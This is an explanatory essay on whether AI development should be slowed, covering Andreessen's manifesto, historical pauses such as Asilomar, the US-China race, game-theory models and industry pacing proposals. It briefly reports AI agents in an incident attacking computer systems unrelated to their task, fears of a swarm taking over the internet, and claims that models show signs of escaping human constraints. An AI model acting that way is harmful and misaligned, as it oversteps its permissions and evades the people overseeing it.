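Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is an online movement that wants technology, and AI above all, to advance as fast as possible. Andreessen put two of its pseudonymous founders, @BasedBeffJezos and @bayeslord, at the top of his list of "patron saints". Both he and the movement borrow the philosopher Nick Land's idea of "technocapital", in which technology and markets drive each other onwards. The e/acc manifesto asserts that "this engine cannot be stopped" and that going back is not an option.

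Andreessen's position is different, although readers often confuse the two. He defines accelerationism as the "conscious and deliberate propulsion of technological development", and he quotes the physicist David Deutsch's view that the future is open and not predetermined. His argument depends on that view. If nobody could stop technological development, nobody could slow it down either, and he could not accuse anyone of murder for doing so.

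Allies have since made bolder claims about inevitability. One essay, which the Cosmos Institute quotes and disputes, argues that the future course of civilisation "has already been fixed" by physical constraints and economic incentives. It claims that companies will inevitably build AI agents that replace whole jobs, and that people can only choose whether to speed this up or wait for others to do it. Andreessen's firm seems content with the original manifesto. On January 1, 2026, it reposted *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz* (Horowitz and Andreessen, 2023), a conversation in which the firm's founders answer questions about the manifesto.

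### From growth in general to AI in particular

Andreessen's claims about the past are well supported. People live far better than they did in 1700, and technology is a large part of the reason. His examples include vaccines, electric light and the Green Revolution in farming.

But technology can be beneficial overall even if some technologies are harmful. Suppose a century produces ten big technologies. Nine of them each add 100 units to human welfare, and the tenth subtracts 300. Technology as a whole has added 600, but hurrying the tenth would still have been a mistake. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) argues that someone who loves technology should want the good kinds and refuse the bad ones, and that this is no more Luddite than refusing radioactive toothpaste.

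Past growth also came from technologies that were subject to safety rules. Vaccines go through trials before they reach the public, and electricians wire houses according to codes. So we can't infer from past growth that vaccines or electricity would have done as much good without those precautions.

A better argument for Andreessen's position starts with a figure he takes from the economist William Nordhaus, that innovators capture only about 2% of the value their technologies create. A developer that keeps so little of the benefit may abandon useful products if rules make it pay the costs. Suppose a tool brings society 1,000 of benefit and 600 of harm. The developer collects 2% of the benefit, or 20. If it had to pay for all the harm, it would drop a tool that leaves society 400 better off. This problem is real and can justify research subsidies or limits on liability.

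However, a developer that pays for none of the harm would collect its 20 and release the tool even if the harm were 5,000. Its incentives are about right when it bears the same share of the harm as it receives of the benefit. If that share is 2%, it would release a tool that does 600 of harm, because it would pay only 12, but hold back one that does 1,500, because it would pay 30. Andreessen counts the benefits to everyone else but leaves out the harms to them.

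### Whose lives, how many, and by when?

The manifesto mentions deaths from car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire in war. It doesn't specify what system would prevent them, how many people it would save or when. With RAND's model of self-driving cars, readers could at least change the assumptions and see how the projected number of deaths changed.

A checkable claim would be something like "If 200 hospitals start using this sepsis software in March, it will prevent about 900 deaths a year." A hospital could then ask where the 900 came from. The manifesto's "any deceleration" is also too strong. Epic's sepsis tool missed most cases, so delaying it until the company had fixed it would probably have led to few additional deaths.

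Caution in medicine has probably killed people. To test a vaccine, researchers usually vaccinate volunteers and wait to see who catches the disease in ordinary life. In a human challenge trial, they infect the volunteers on purpose, which is faster. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* estimates that challenge trials might have brought COVID-19 vaccines forward by more than a month and saved many thousands of lives. Ethics rules and the boards that enforce them hindered such trials. Andreessen needs cases like this one, with a specific product, a delay and a rough estimate of the lives lost.

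Grace gives another example, although she uses it to show that delay is common. The FDA banned human trials of vaccines against strep A bacteria from the 1970s to the 2000s, while strep A infections killed 500,000 people a year worldwide. Nobody knows whether the early vaccine candidates would have worked, or how many of those people an earlier vaccine would have saved.

Regulators have a reason to err in this direction. AI Impacts points out that people blame them for approving something that goes wrong, but seldom for refusing something that would have gone well. The best-known case for caution is thalidomide. In 1960 and 1961 Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the FDA, kept asking for more safety data on the drug while companies were selling it to pregnant women in other countries. It caused severe birth defects in thousands of children abroad, and her delay spared the United States most of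 that harm.

Safety rules can also help a product spread. Patients can't test pills themselves, but a doctor who trusts the approval process can prescribe a new drug without running a trial first. American aircraft makers and airlines asked for federal safety rules in the 1920s because they doubted that flying could become a big business without them, and in 1926 Congress passed a law that led to licences for pilots and certificates for aircraft. Air travel became a mass market under heavy regulation. We can't know whether it would have grown faster or slower without the rules, but the companies that expected to benefit from them were in a good position to judge whether they would help.

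The comparison suggests that an approval process may well speed adoption of an AI product when buyers can't judge it themselves and a bad experience with one brand puts them off all of them. Software that reads chest scans seems to fit that description. A program that suggests recipes fits it less well, because buyers can judge the recipes for themselves and a long approval process would mostly add delay.

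### Nuclear power

Nuclear power is the favourite example of people who think caution has gone too far. Andreessen calls the failure to build more of it perhaps the most catastrophic mistake in Western society in his lifetime. He also claims that the precautionary principle was invented to stop nuclear power, though histories usually trace it to West German clean-air policy in the early 1970s. The computer scientist and entrepreneur Andrew Ng makes a similar comparison in a letter to readers, *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public* (Ng, 2026). He says that oil companies spread fear of nuclear energy for years, causing millions of premature deaths from the air pollution of other fuels.

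The case studies that AI Impacts summarises support much of this. They attribute a tenfold rise in the cost of building American plants to safety oversight, and find that some countries' restrictions led to the loss of tens of billions of dollars and thousands of lives a year. These findings fit Ng's "millions" of deaths only if restrictions led to about 40,000 or more deaths a year worldwide for fifty years, which is possible because coal smoke kills many people. In explaining the cause, AI Impacts puts much more weight than Ng does on public outcry and on accidents such as Chernobyl.

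Restricting deployment also made the technology improve more slowly. Until about 1970, each doubling of total nuclear capacity cut the cost of a kilowatt by a constant fraction. If that fraction were 20%, three doublings would bring the cost down to 51% of where it started, while stopping after one would leave it at 80%. Builders who stop early also learn less about safety. AI Impacts describes a worse version of this problem in geoengineering, the deliberate cooling of the climate, where opponents object that nobody has shown it to be safe but have also blocked the small experiments that could provide evidence. A rule that kept AI systems from the public until they were safe, and also prevented the trials that could show it, would have the same problem.

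Andreessen is right that caution can kill. But nuclear power is also the clearest proof that societies can hold back a technology worth a great deal of money, which is why Grace lists it too. France built many plants and Italy banned them, but both had safety rules, so nuclear power is not a test of having rules against having none.

Promoters of AI might also draw the lesson that, if they want it to spread for decades, they have a strong reason to prevent an early disaster that would shape how people see it. People still cite Fukushima and Chernobyl when they argue against new reactors, even ones with quite different designs. Kalra worried about a similar backlash against self-driving cars.

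### What people have delayed or refused

Grace's 2022 essay challenges the assumption that slowing a technology would be radical and unheard of. She lists valuable technologies that people have slowed for safety or ethical reasons, including fracking, genetically modified food, geoengineering and much medical research. She also thinks that economic pressure is weaker than people suppose. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939, even though infections killed about 300,000 Americans in 1930 alone. Nobody opposed the drug during those eleven years, so the delay shows that economic incentives do not always lead people to develop a valuable technology immediately.

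People may underestimate how common restraint is because they seldom hear about things nobody built. Matthijs Maas makes this point in *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022). He counts 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that governments started or considered, and says they abandoned most of them.

#### Recombinant DNA

The most famous voluntary pause began in 1971, when Janet Mertz, a student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford, told a summer course about an experiment she was planning. She meant to put genes from SV40, a virus that causes tumours, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Her instructor feared that the altered bacteria might spread cancer genes among people, and Mertz dropped the experiment, as Yi (2025) recounts in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*.

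In July 1974 Berg and other leading biologists asked scientists everywhere to stop giving bacteria resistance genes that their species didn't already have, and to stop joining genes from animal viruses to plasmids, the small rings of DNA that copy themselves inside bacteria. Everybody complied, according to *The recombinant DNA controversy* (Berg and Singer, 1995). About seven months later, a conference at Asilomar in California replaced the pause with strict safety guidelines. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) required every institution it funded to follow its own version, and private companies followed it voluntarily, as Imperiale and Casadevall (2025) note in *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*.

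The feared hazards never appeared. After twenty years and millions of experiments, most of this research was free of regulation, and the technique had produced human insulin and new vaccines. Nobody knew in 1974 that this would happen, and finding out justified delaying some experiments by a few months, though an accelerationist could say that the pause was for nothing. Berg and Singer, who both helped bring the pause about and had reason to view it favorably, think it also helped scientists avoid restrictive legislation.

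Other accounts are less flattering. Yi shows that Stanford applied for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, during the pause, and that researchers in San Francisco broke the new rules in the race to clone the insulin gene. *Scientific slop*, a 2026 paper on AI in genomics, attributes the end of most restrictions to competition, while Berg and Singer credit the evidence that the work was safe. Both probably mattered. Even in the less flattering accounts, the pause itself held until the conference.

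It held because the researchers were few, they proposed it themselves, and most of them worked in public institutions. The number of AI developers is also somewhat limited, since only a handful of companies can afford to train the most capable systems. But Quartz's *What AI mavens can learn from a 1975 genetics conference* notes that most of today's AI scientists, unlike the gene researchers, work for private companies. A company that pauses loses sales, and no single funder can enforce the rules as the NIH did.

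#### Human cloning

Scottish scientists announced Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell, in 1997. Nobody has since credibly shown that they cloned a baby, and many countries forbid it. Grace is struck that very different countries reached similar policies on human cloning and on altering human genes without explicit agreement, even though genetic improvements might make a country more competitive. A scientist in China who edited the genes of babies went to prison there.

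Human cloning was fairly easy to give up because most people find it repellent, the risk to the child is obvious, and couples who want children have other treatments. These reasons don't apply to AI as a whole, and hundreds of millions of people use chatbots every week. But a taboo might well hold against particular uses, such as software that makes sexual images of children.

#### Supersonic airliners

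In 1971 the US Congress stopped paying for an American supersonic airliner, and in 1973 the government banned civilian supersonic flights over land because of the noise. Britain and France went ahead with Concorde, which carried passengers from 1976 to 2003. Millions of voters could hear the sonic boom, and they could influence the governments that funded the aircraft. But the aircraft also burned so much fuel that few airlines wanted them, so it is hard to say how much of the retreat from supersonic travel was restraint and how much was poor business. In June 2025 President Trump ordered officials to lift the American ban. AI shares little with this case, because private investors pay for most of it and many of its harms happen quietly, as they did to the children who used Character.AI.

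#### How much of this carries over to AI

Maas doubts that AI will be as easy to restrain as the technologies he studied. Several of them took years to build and earned nothing along the way, or belonged to a single institution that could cancel them, or were widely disliked. AI companies can sell each version while they work on the next. A commenter on *Muddling along is more likely than dystopia*, a post on the forum LessWrong, contrasts AI with nuclear power, arguing that a company can train and release an AI system within a year and perhaps break even a few years later, so politicians will find it harder to build support for strict rules.

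AI Impacts adds that inspectors can easily recognise a nuclear power station under construction, but may not be able to tell a data centre training an AI model from one updating a search engine. Efforts to stop AI might also have to succeed more completely than efforts to stop nuclear power. Stopping half of all reactors would remove roughly half the danger, but stopping half of all AI projects might not be enough if a single system could endanger the whole world.

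These are good reasons to doubt a worldwide ban lasting decades, but much weaker reasons not to delay a particular release. The gene researchers sustained a seven-month pause with a letter and a conference, and many safety tests would take less time. Grace says she could go either way on whether near-term efforts to slow AI are a good idea, and mainly objects to dismissing them without much thought.

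### People who dislike AI and think it is here to stay

Some critics of AI also call it unstoppable. The programmer and ecologist Alice Cecile thinks AI is "an unfolding disaster" that strengthens surveillance and threatens people's livelihoods. Yet in *AI sucks. Hating it is not enough* (Cecile, 2026), she tells fellow critics that "we cannot uninvent it", that boycotts won't end it, and that governments can barely regulate it in any way that matters. She knows this sounds like the boosters' "get on board or get left behind", but she wants people to fight over what AI becomes and to adapt to it without necessarily adopting it.

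The health researcher Maria Alejandra Pinero de Plaza takes a similar view in *AI is already here* (Research Communities by Springer Nature, 2026). She observes that convenience and commercial incentives usually spread a technology before the public has any say in its terms. She cites historical research on 130 technologies in 228 countries, which found that newer, smaller and simpler ones generally spread faster. Her central question is whether citizens can gain enough collective power to redirect a technology they already use.

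Cecile is right that nobody can uninvent AI, but people didn't have to uninvent the other technologies to control whether, where and under what conditions they were used. The method that produced Dolly is in the scientific literature, and Italy's engineers know how a reactor works. Her point does fully apply to a model whose developer has published its weights, the numbers that make it work, because copies spread and no recall can reach them all. The decision before publication is then more important, since the developer can't correct a mistake by withdrawing the model the way OpenAI withdrew its flattering update.

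### The charge of "technopanic"

Promoters of AI counter that fear distorts policy more than hype does. *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects* (Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley, 2024) is the most developed version of this argument. It defines a technopanic as an intense public, political and academic response to a new technology or medium. Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley grant that AI can pose real threats and that many critics argue calmly. They object to "fear appeals and threat inflation", which they think push calmer discussion aside and could lead politicians to pass rules that stop useful inventions.

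They have plenty of examples. A *Time* magazine cover in June 2023 announced "THE END OF HUMANITY". Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had already argued in the same magazine that governments should be willing to destroy rogue data centres by airstrike. An editor at *American Affairs* wanted a "Butlerian Jihad", named after the war against thinking machines in the *Dune* novels.

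Weiss-Blatt and colleagues list several signs of the panic mentality, including quasi-religious language, references to dystopian films, demands for sweeping intervention and silence about trade-offs. These signs help identify a style of argument, but they can't show that a warning is false. Their definition of technopanic requires only that the response be intense, not that it be exaggerated. An intense response to thalidomide, for example, would have been correct. Yudkowsky's proposal is less extreme than it looks if he is right about how likely AI is to kill everyone, and showing that he is wrong requires rebutting his reasons.

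The manifesto would also do badly on this checklist. Andreessen says he brings "the good news", names patron saints, compares AI to the Philosopher's Stone, and wants to get rid of the precautionary principle "with extreme prejudice". He gives no example of an AI system whose release should have been delayed. Intemann's terms fit better than "technopanic" because she applies the same tests to exaggerated benefits and exaggerated risks.

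Ng makes a narrower accusation. He respects people who sincerely fear human extinction, though he disagrees with them. He worries about a British group that tested many alarming messages about AI on the public. It found that extinction persuaded few people, that warfare and the environment worked better, and that job losses and harm to children moved people to act. Ng expects campaigners to switch to whichever messages work. He also accuses big AI companies of exaggerating danger to block free, open models that compete with their own, and says that some firms blame AI for layoffs caused by overhiring during the pandemic.

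A campaigner who worries about one thing and talks about another is misleading people, and Ng is right to object. But political and advertising campaigns routinely test messages to learn what persuades people, and a persuasive message may still be true. Ng says that AI in warfare alarms him and that harm to children deserves serious attention. The parents who sued Character.AI were concerned about that harm for reasons unrelated to message testing.

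It is harder to tell whether fear has changed regulation. There was little sign of this at the federal level in 2026, when the FDA was loosening its guidance and President Trump was rejecting calls for a slowdown. Ng agrees that the campaigners failed there and says they have moved to the states. He supports a White House proposal for federal law to override state laws that limit AI development, because he fears one badly designed state law could hold back AI everywhere. States would keep their zoning powers and general consumer protection laws.

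Ng also asks people to weigh AI's benefits against its likely harms scientifically. A legislature considering a bill on chatbots for teenagers could start by asking the companies how many teenagers use their chatbots, how many have been harmed, and what evidence they have that the rest are better off.

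## Competition with China: the argument that someone else will build it

People who accept every warning about AI may still oppose slowing it down, because they expect China to build the same systems anyway. Since 2025, American officials have used this argument against state laws, against federal checks on new models, and against a slowdown that the heads of leading AI companies had asked for.

### The fight over state AI laws

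In January 2025 President Trump revoked an order by President Biden that had required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government. Congress had passed no general law on AI safety, so most binding rules came from the states.

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed, by a single vote, a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Supporters said that fifty different sets of rules would burden American companies and so help China. The complaint has some force. A company usually offers the same model to the whole country, so the strictest state can end up setting the rule for everyone, and its legislators have little reason to consider the burdens it creates elsewhere. But the usual remedy is a federal standard that replaces the state ones, and the bill did not include one.

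The moratorium would have exempted general laws that treat AI like anything else, so Kentucky could probably still have sued Character.AI for violating consumer protection law. But California probably couldn't have enforced two laws it passed that autumn. One requires companies that offer companion chatbots to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. The other requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents.

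Forty state attorneys general and seventeen Republican governors opposed the moratorium on state AI laws. Its supporters in the Senate tried to save it by tying it to federal broadband money, but on July 1, 2025 senators voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Marsha Blackburn, the Tennessee Republican who led the effort to remove it, didn't want to stop states from protecting children and musicians before Congress had done so. Most of these senators also wanted the United States to stay ahead of China, but they evidently didn't think this required giving up such laws.

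Three weeks later the White House published its AI Action Plan, *Winning the Race*, which opens by describing the country as "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. Most of the plan was about removing obstacles. It recommended that federal agencies consider a state's AI rules when handing out AI funding, and that officials review Biden-era investigations of companies. But it also supported some safety work, recommending that the most advanced models be tested for national security risks and that research into how models work be funded.

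In December 2025, after an attempt to ban state AI laws through the annual defence bill had failed, Trump signed an order against them. He told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge the laws in court and the Commerce Department to list the most burdensome ones, and he put some broadband money at risk for states that kept them. According to the order, American companies "must be free to innovate without cumbersome regulation" if they are to win. A president can't repeal a state law, but a legislature may hesitate to pass one if it expects a lawsuit or a lost grant. Trump also asked officials to draft a federal law that would override state rules, with exceptions that included child safety.

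In June 2026 Trump signed another order, which let companies decide whether the government reviews their new models, as Garekar reports. Yet the same month the White House banned two of Anthropic's most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, for a couple of weeks because it feared people could get around their cybersecurity safeguards. It had to use export control law, since no law on AI safety existed. The government was evidently willing to hold up one of the country's leading AI companies when it thought the danger was serious, though the ban was much shorter than most proposed pauses.

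The race argument is weakest against laws like California's. A procedure for responding to suicidal users doesn't slow the training of a more powerful model, and writing a safety plan takes a small part of a large company's staff. Anyone who uses China as a reason to block such a law should be able to estimate how many weeks it would delay US progress. Trump said in September 2026 that the US was "leading by a lot", almost nine months after California's law on safety plans took effect. The law may still have slowed US companies, but it clearly didn't end the US lead.

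### "Whoever wins AI wins"

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), which calls on companies to improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. He gave two reasons. AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and in an incident involving OpenAI, a swarm of AI agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to their task. He worried that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

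Trump rejected the idea the next day. "Whoever wins AI wins", he told reporters in Ireland, and he said unnamed "negative forces" were warning of things that wouldn't happen, according to ABC13 Houston's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). House Speaker Mike Johnson accepted that AI needed some guardrails but said losing the lead to China would be a national security threat. Two weeks later Trump compared the fears to a hoax and said the country "is not going to be putting on brakes", according to *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026). He also ruled out cooperating with China on the technology, saying, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other".

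Trump's reasons don't fit together very well. If the fears are a hoax, the US has no reason to slow down even without a rival, and China is irrelevant. If they are partly true, a large lead weakens the race argument, because the US could probably delay somewhat without falling behind.

David Sacks, an investor who has shaped much of Trump's AI policy, objected instead that Amodei and the other executives were the ones setting the pace, and that the easiest way to avoid building superintelligence was "for you to agree not to build it". He also suspected them of wanting rules that would hobble newer competitors. He had a point in that any company can delay its own model. But Amodei worried that a company that does so loses ground to the others, and an agreement among competitors to slow down could break antitrust law. Sacks added that companies face enormous liability if their products enable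 a damaging cyberattack. If he is right, they already have a selfish reason to be careful, and that reason would disappear if Congress or the courts limited their liability in the name of competition with China.

On September 29, six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House accord on safety. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes it as a one-page pact that asks for four layers of checks, including outside evaluators and supervision by independent boards. Trump called it "morally binding", meaning no court can enforce it. The accord made outside checks more respectable but gave no regulator the power to delay a release.

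The same day, Trump ordered the federal government to replace "AI" with "Super Intelligence" in official usage. In 1976, Drew McDermott advised giving programs dull names until someone had shown what they could do. The new name also raises the apparent stakes of the race, since losing a contest over "super intelligence" sounds worse than falling behind in software.

At the APEC summit in Shenzhen on November 19, Trump said AI was "almost completely good" but had bad elements that needed careful management, according to IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026). He still opposed "any form of robust regulation".

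### Two games

Game theorists study situations in which the best choice depends on what someone else does. Two simple games show why people who agree that a race is dangerous may still disagree about whether to join it. In both, the US and China each choose either to pace their AI development, taking the time to make it safe, or to race. The first number in each cell is how good the result is for the US, and the second is how good it is for China.

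The prisoner's dilemma looks like this:

| | China paces | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US paces** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **US races** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If China paces, the US gets a payoff of 5 by racing and 3 by pacing. If China races, the US gets 1 by racing and 0 by pacing. Racing is better either way, and China faces the same payoffs. So both race and get 1, although each would get 3 if both paced. Only a change in the payoffs can prevent this, because racing is better even for a country that knows what the other intends.

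In an assurance game, winning alone is worth less than being safe together:

| | China paces | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US paces** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **US races** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Now the best reply to pacing is pacing, and the best reply to racing is racing. Suppose the US thinks that China will pace with probability *p*. Pacing then gives it 4*p* on average, and racing gives it 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + *p*. Pacing is better when

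4*p* > 2 + *p*, or *p* > 2/3.

At *p* = 0.8, pacing gives 3.2 and racing gives 2.8. At *p* = 0.5, pacing gives 2 and racing gives 2.5. So in this game, an American government that hears every day that China will surely race will decide to race, even though it would prefer that both sides paced. Chinese officials who hear the US promise never to slow down will reach the same conclusion, so claiming that the rival will race makes a race more likely.

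Which of the two games a government is playing depends on how likely it thinks it is to lose control of a powerful AI. In the prisoner's dilemma, the side that races alone gets 5 because it ends up with a powerful AI that it controls. If there is a probability *x* that it loses control and gets nothing, racing alone is worth 5(1 − *x*). When *x* is above 40%, that is less than the 3 it would get if both sides held back. A government that thinks the danger is that large is playing an assurance game. One that thinks the danger is close to zero is still in the prisoner's dilemma, or may see nothing wrong with both sides racing. Much of the disagreement about China is therefore about how hard powerful AI is to control.

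In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) makes a similar point about Amodei. He asks why we should assume that the US will still control AI if it becomes so powerful that it outweighs factories, energy, alliances and everything else that makes a country strong. Bauschard agrees that the US can't simply stop while China continues. But he wants people who talk about a lead to specify which capabilities they mean, how large the lead has to be, and how a slightly better model would produce military domination.

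### How a close race reduces safety

Countries and companies can also choose how careful to be. *Racing to the Precipice*, a 2013 paper by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team's capability is drawn at random between 0 and μ, and each team chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability *s*; otherwise it causes a disaster for everyone.

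A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival wins safely, where *e* stands for enmity. When *e* is 1, a team thinks a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster.

If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, *n* teams will settle on a safety level of

*s* = μ / (*n* × *e*),

or 1 if the formula gives more than 1. With two teams, full enmity and μ = 1, safety is 0.5, so there is a 50% chance of disaster. With five such teams the chance is 80%. If the two teams mind each other's victory only half as much, safety rises to 1 and the danger disappears.

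Knowing more about capabilities can make disaster more likely. If two teams know exactly how far apart they are, the leader chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by the enmity *e*, up to a maximum of 1. If it were any more careful, the rival would have reason to cut corners to overtake it, so the leader is less careful when the race is close. With full enmity and μ = 1, the average lead is one third, so the average chance of disaster rises from 50% to about 67%.

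In the model, the first team to finish wins everything and every bit of safety slows a team down. In reality, safety work sometimes makes a product better, and a rival that finishes a month later may still matter a great deal. But the model still gives a reason to care about enmity as well as speed. If the US extends its lead from 0.3 to 0.4 with measures that raise enmity from 0.6 to 0.9, its safety level falls from 0.50 to 0.44.

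### How far behind is China?

The gap between the two countries seems to be a matter of months. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, published in December 2026, Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that the best Chinese model with downloadable weights, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. In October, the research group Epoch AI estimated that open models were six to seven months behind closed ones in cybersecurity. Neither figure includes models that companies haven't released.

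A three-month lead over China would give the US little time to slow down for safety. If the US stopped for six months and China continued at the same speed, the US would end up three months behind. Anyone who wants a long pause by one country alone has to accept falling behind or explain why it wouldn't happen.

Chinese companies may get some of their speed from following American ones. They can study American products and published methods, and see which approaches have already worked. If American companies slowed down, Chinese companies would have less to copy, so the American lead would shrink by less than the length of the pause. But a follower only three months behind can probably do a lot on its own.

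### What Chinese officials say

President Xi Jinping has publicly asked for limits of some kind on AI. At the White House in September 2026, he urged safeguards to keep it under human control, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that he repeated the call in Shenzhen in November. There he also called AI and the digital economy "the engines of innovation-driven growth" and wanted industries to use more AI.

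On November 3 China's economic planning agency said it would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to the ifeng article *China fits AI with a "safety valve"*. Later that month *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay warning that advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, considers this the strongest language on the subject in an outlet this authoritative, according to the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026).

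According to the same post, the *Qiushi* essay didn't call for slowing down, and some readers may take its warning as the journal's own view and not a change of policy. Chinese companies, meanwhile, talk openly about having AI improve itself. Zhipu, for example, wants its next model to be "fully self-training". Parekh (2026) compared essays on AI risk by the heads of American labs and found that Chinese leaders weren't writing similar ones.

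This evidence fits a government that takes some of the dangers seriously and also wants its companies to catch up. The race argument usually needs a much stronger claim, that China will race whatever the US does. Chinese officials' behaviour doesn't support that claim very well, though it would also be naive to conclude that China will pace whatever the US does. Smith (2026) argues in *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* that safety advocates should try to make China "properly scared". In terms of the games, that would raise China's estimate of *x* and make pacing more attractive to it.

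The two governments have also agreed on a few modest steps. After their September summit, they said they would set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. On November 20, one day after rejecting robust regulation, Trump said he and Xi would "do some joint guardrails". His Treasury secretary said both leaders also want people to keep a role in military decisions. jacquesthibs notes that the official Chinese account adds little detail. A hotline lets each side learn more quickly whether an alarming event was an accident or an attack, though it doesn't slow either side down.

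### Could anyone check an agreement?

Neither government would trust the other's word. The first game shows roughly how reliable the checking would have to be. Suppose both sides agree to pace, and a side that secretly races is caught with probability *d*. If it is caught, the other side races too, and both get 1. Cheating is then worth 5(1 − *d*) + *d* on average, which is less than 3 when *d* is above one half. Inspectors who catch more than half of all cheating would therefore make honesty the better policy, provided the other side is honest too. If undetected cheating did more damage than in this game, governments would reasonably demand a higher detection rate.

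Training the most capable models takes huge numbers of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity, which are hard to hide. Inspectors could count the chips and use satellite images to look for new data centres. They would find it much harder to see what the chips are doing, and a country could also find a training method that needs fewer of them.

Amodei's first step is meant to address part of this problem. He wants each leading company to give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, as bank supervisors sometimes get, so that they can check the training process as well as the finished model. Anthropic committed to this on its own and has begun working with such evaluators, and in November OpenAI announced agreements with four groups. These arrangements show that a company can let outsiders in without going out of business. But they are voluntary, and it would be much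 harder to arrange for American inspectors to enter a Chinese company, or Chinese inspectors an American one.

### Proposals from inside the industry

In Amodei's other two steps, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law is an obstacle, and democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He doesn't want to halt training. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them, but that an extra year or two would be very useful now because researchers can study how current models go wrong.

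*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published that November, outlines a law that would require risk assessments, testing, audits and embedded evaluators, and would set speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. Amodei still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because, in his view, authoritarian states must not build it first. He therefore accepts part of the race argument, but uses it to oppose stopping, whereas Trump uses it to oppose slowing down.

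On November 30 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. The limits would rise over time, but a company would have to show it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

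An agreement like this needs a way to measure ability. One suggested measure is perplexity, which is easy to calculate and shows how well a model predicts text. A model that gives each actual next word a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, and one that gives it one half has a perplexity of 2, so lower is better.

Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on December 4 with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also argued that a limit based on perplexity would push companies towards reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for succeeding at tasks. That can make a model much better at breaking into computers, for example, without making it better at predicting text, so a company could stay under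 the limit and still build a dangerous model.

So far these are only offers, and none of the companies has stopped competing. Karpf (2026) adds in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed to slow it, and asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself. Karpf agrees that commercial competition is dangerous and that nothing about the future of AI is inevitable. His complaint is a good reason to have legislators set the limits rather than to go without them.

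Prime Minister Andy Burnham announced on November 30 that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies that includes the US and China, to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. However, Burnham has indicated that these international principles should come before a British AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation*. This is a mild form of the race argument, since it delays domestic rules until other countries agree. Britain could require companies to report serious incidents now without much disadvantage to itself.

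### The best case for racing

The most persuasive advocates of staying ahead think AI is dangerous. In an interview with ChinaTalk, Amodei imagines that the US has a two-year lead and spends six months of it making its systems safe, which would still leave it ahead. If the two countries were evenly matched, the US would have to worry both that China's systems were unsafe and that China would use them to dominate the US. *Racing to the Precipice* gives this argument some support, because in its model a longer lead allows the leader to be more careful.

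The other part of the case is that if only the more cautious country holds back, the less cautious one may set the rules, and the cautious country may lose the influence it would need to negotiate a safer arrangement later. Anthropic argues that democracies must lead because whoever leads can shape the norms that govern AI. People who don't trust the American government or its companies with that power will find this less convincing, but many of them would trust the Chinese government even less.

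Neither argument requires the US to release systems before they are safe. A country can stay ahead in research while it tests its products properly, and in Amodei's example the reason to want a lead is that it gives time for testing. He notes that a country can also stay ahead by holding its rival back, and he favours export controls that limit China's access to advanced chips. Days before the Shenzhen summit, the US moved to stop several countries from giving Chinese companies remote access to such chips, according to Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026). Controls can provide more time without anyone compromising on safety, though they may also increase enmity. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* criticises the zero-sum story behind them, in which whoever first reaches something like AGI wins.

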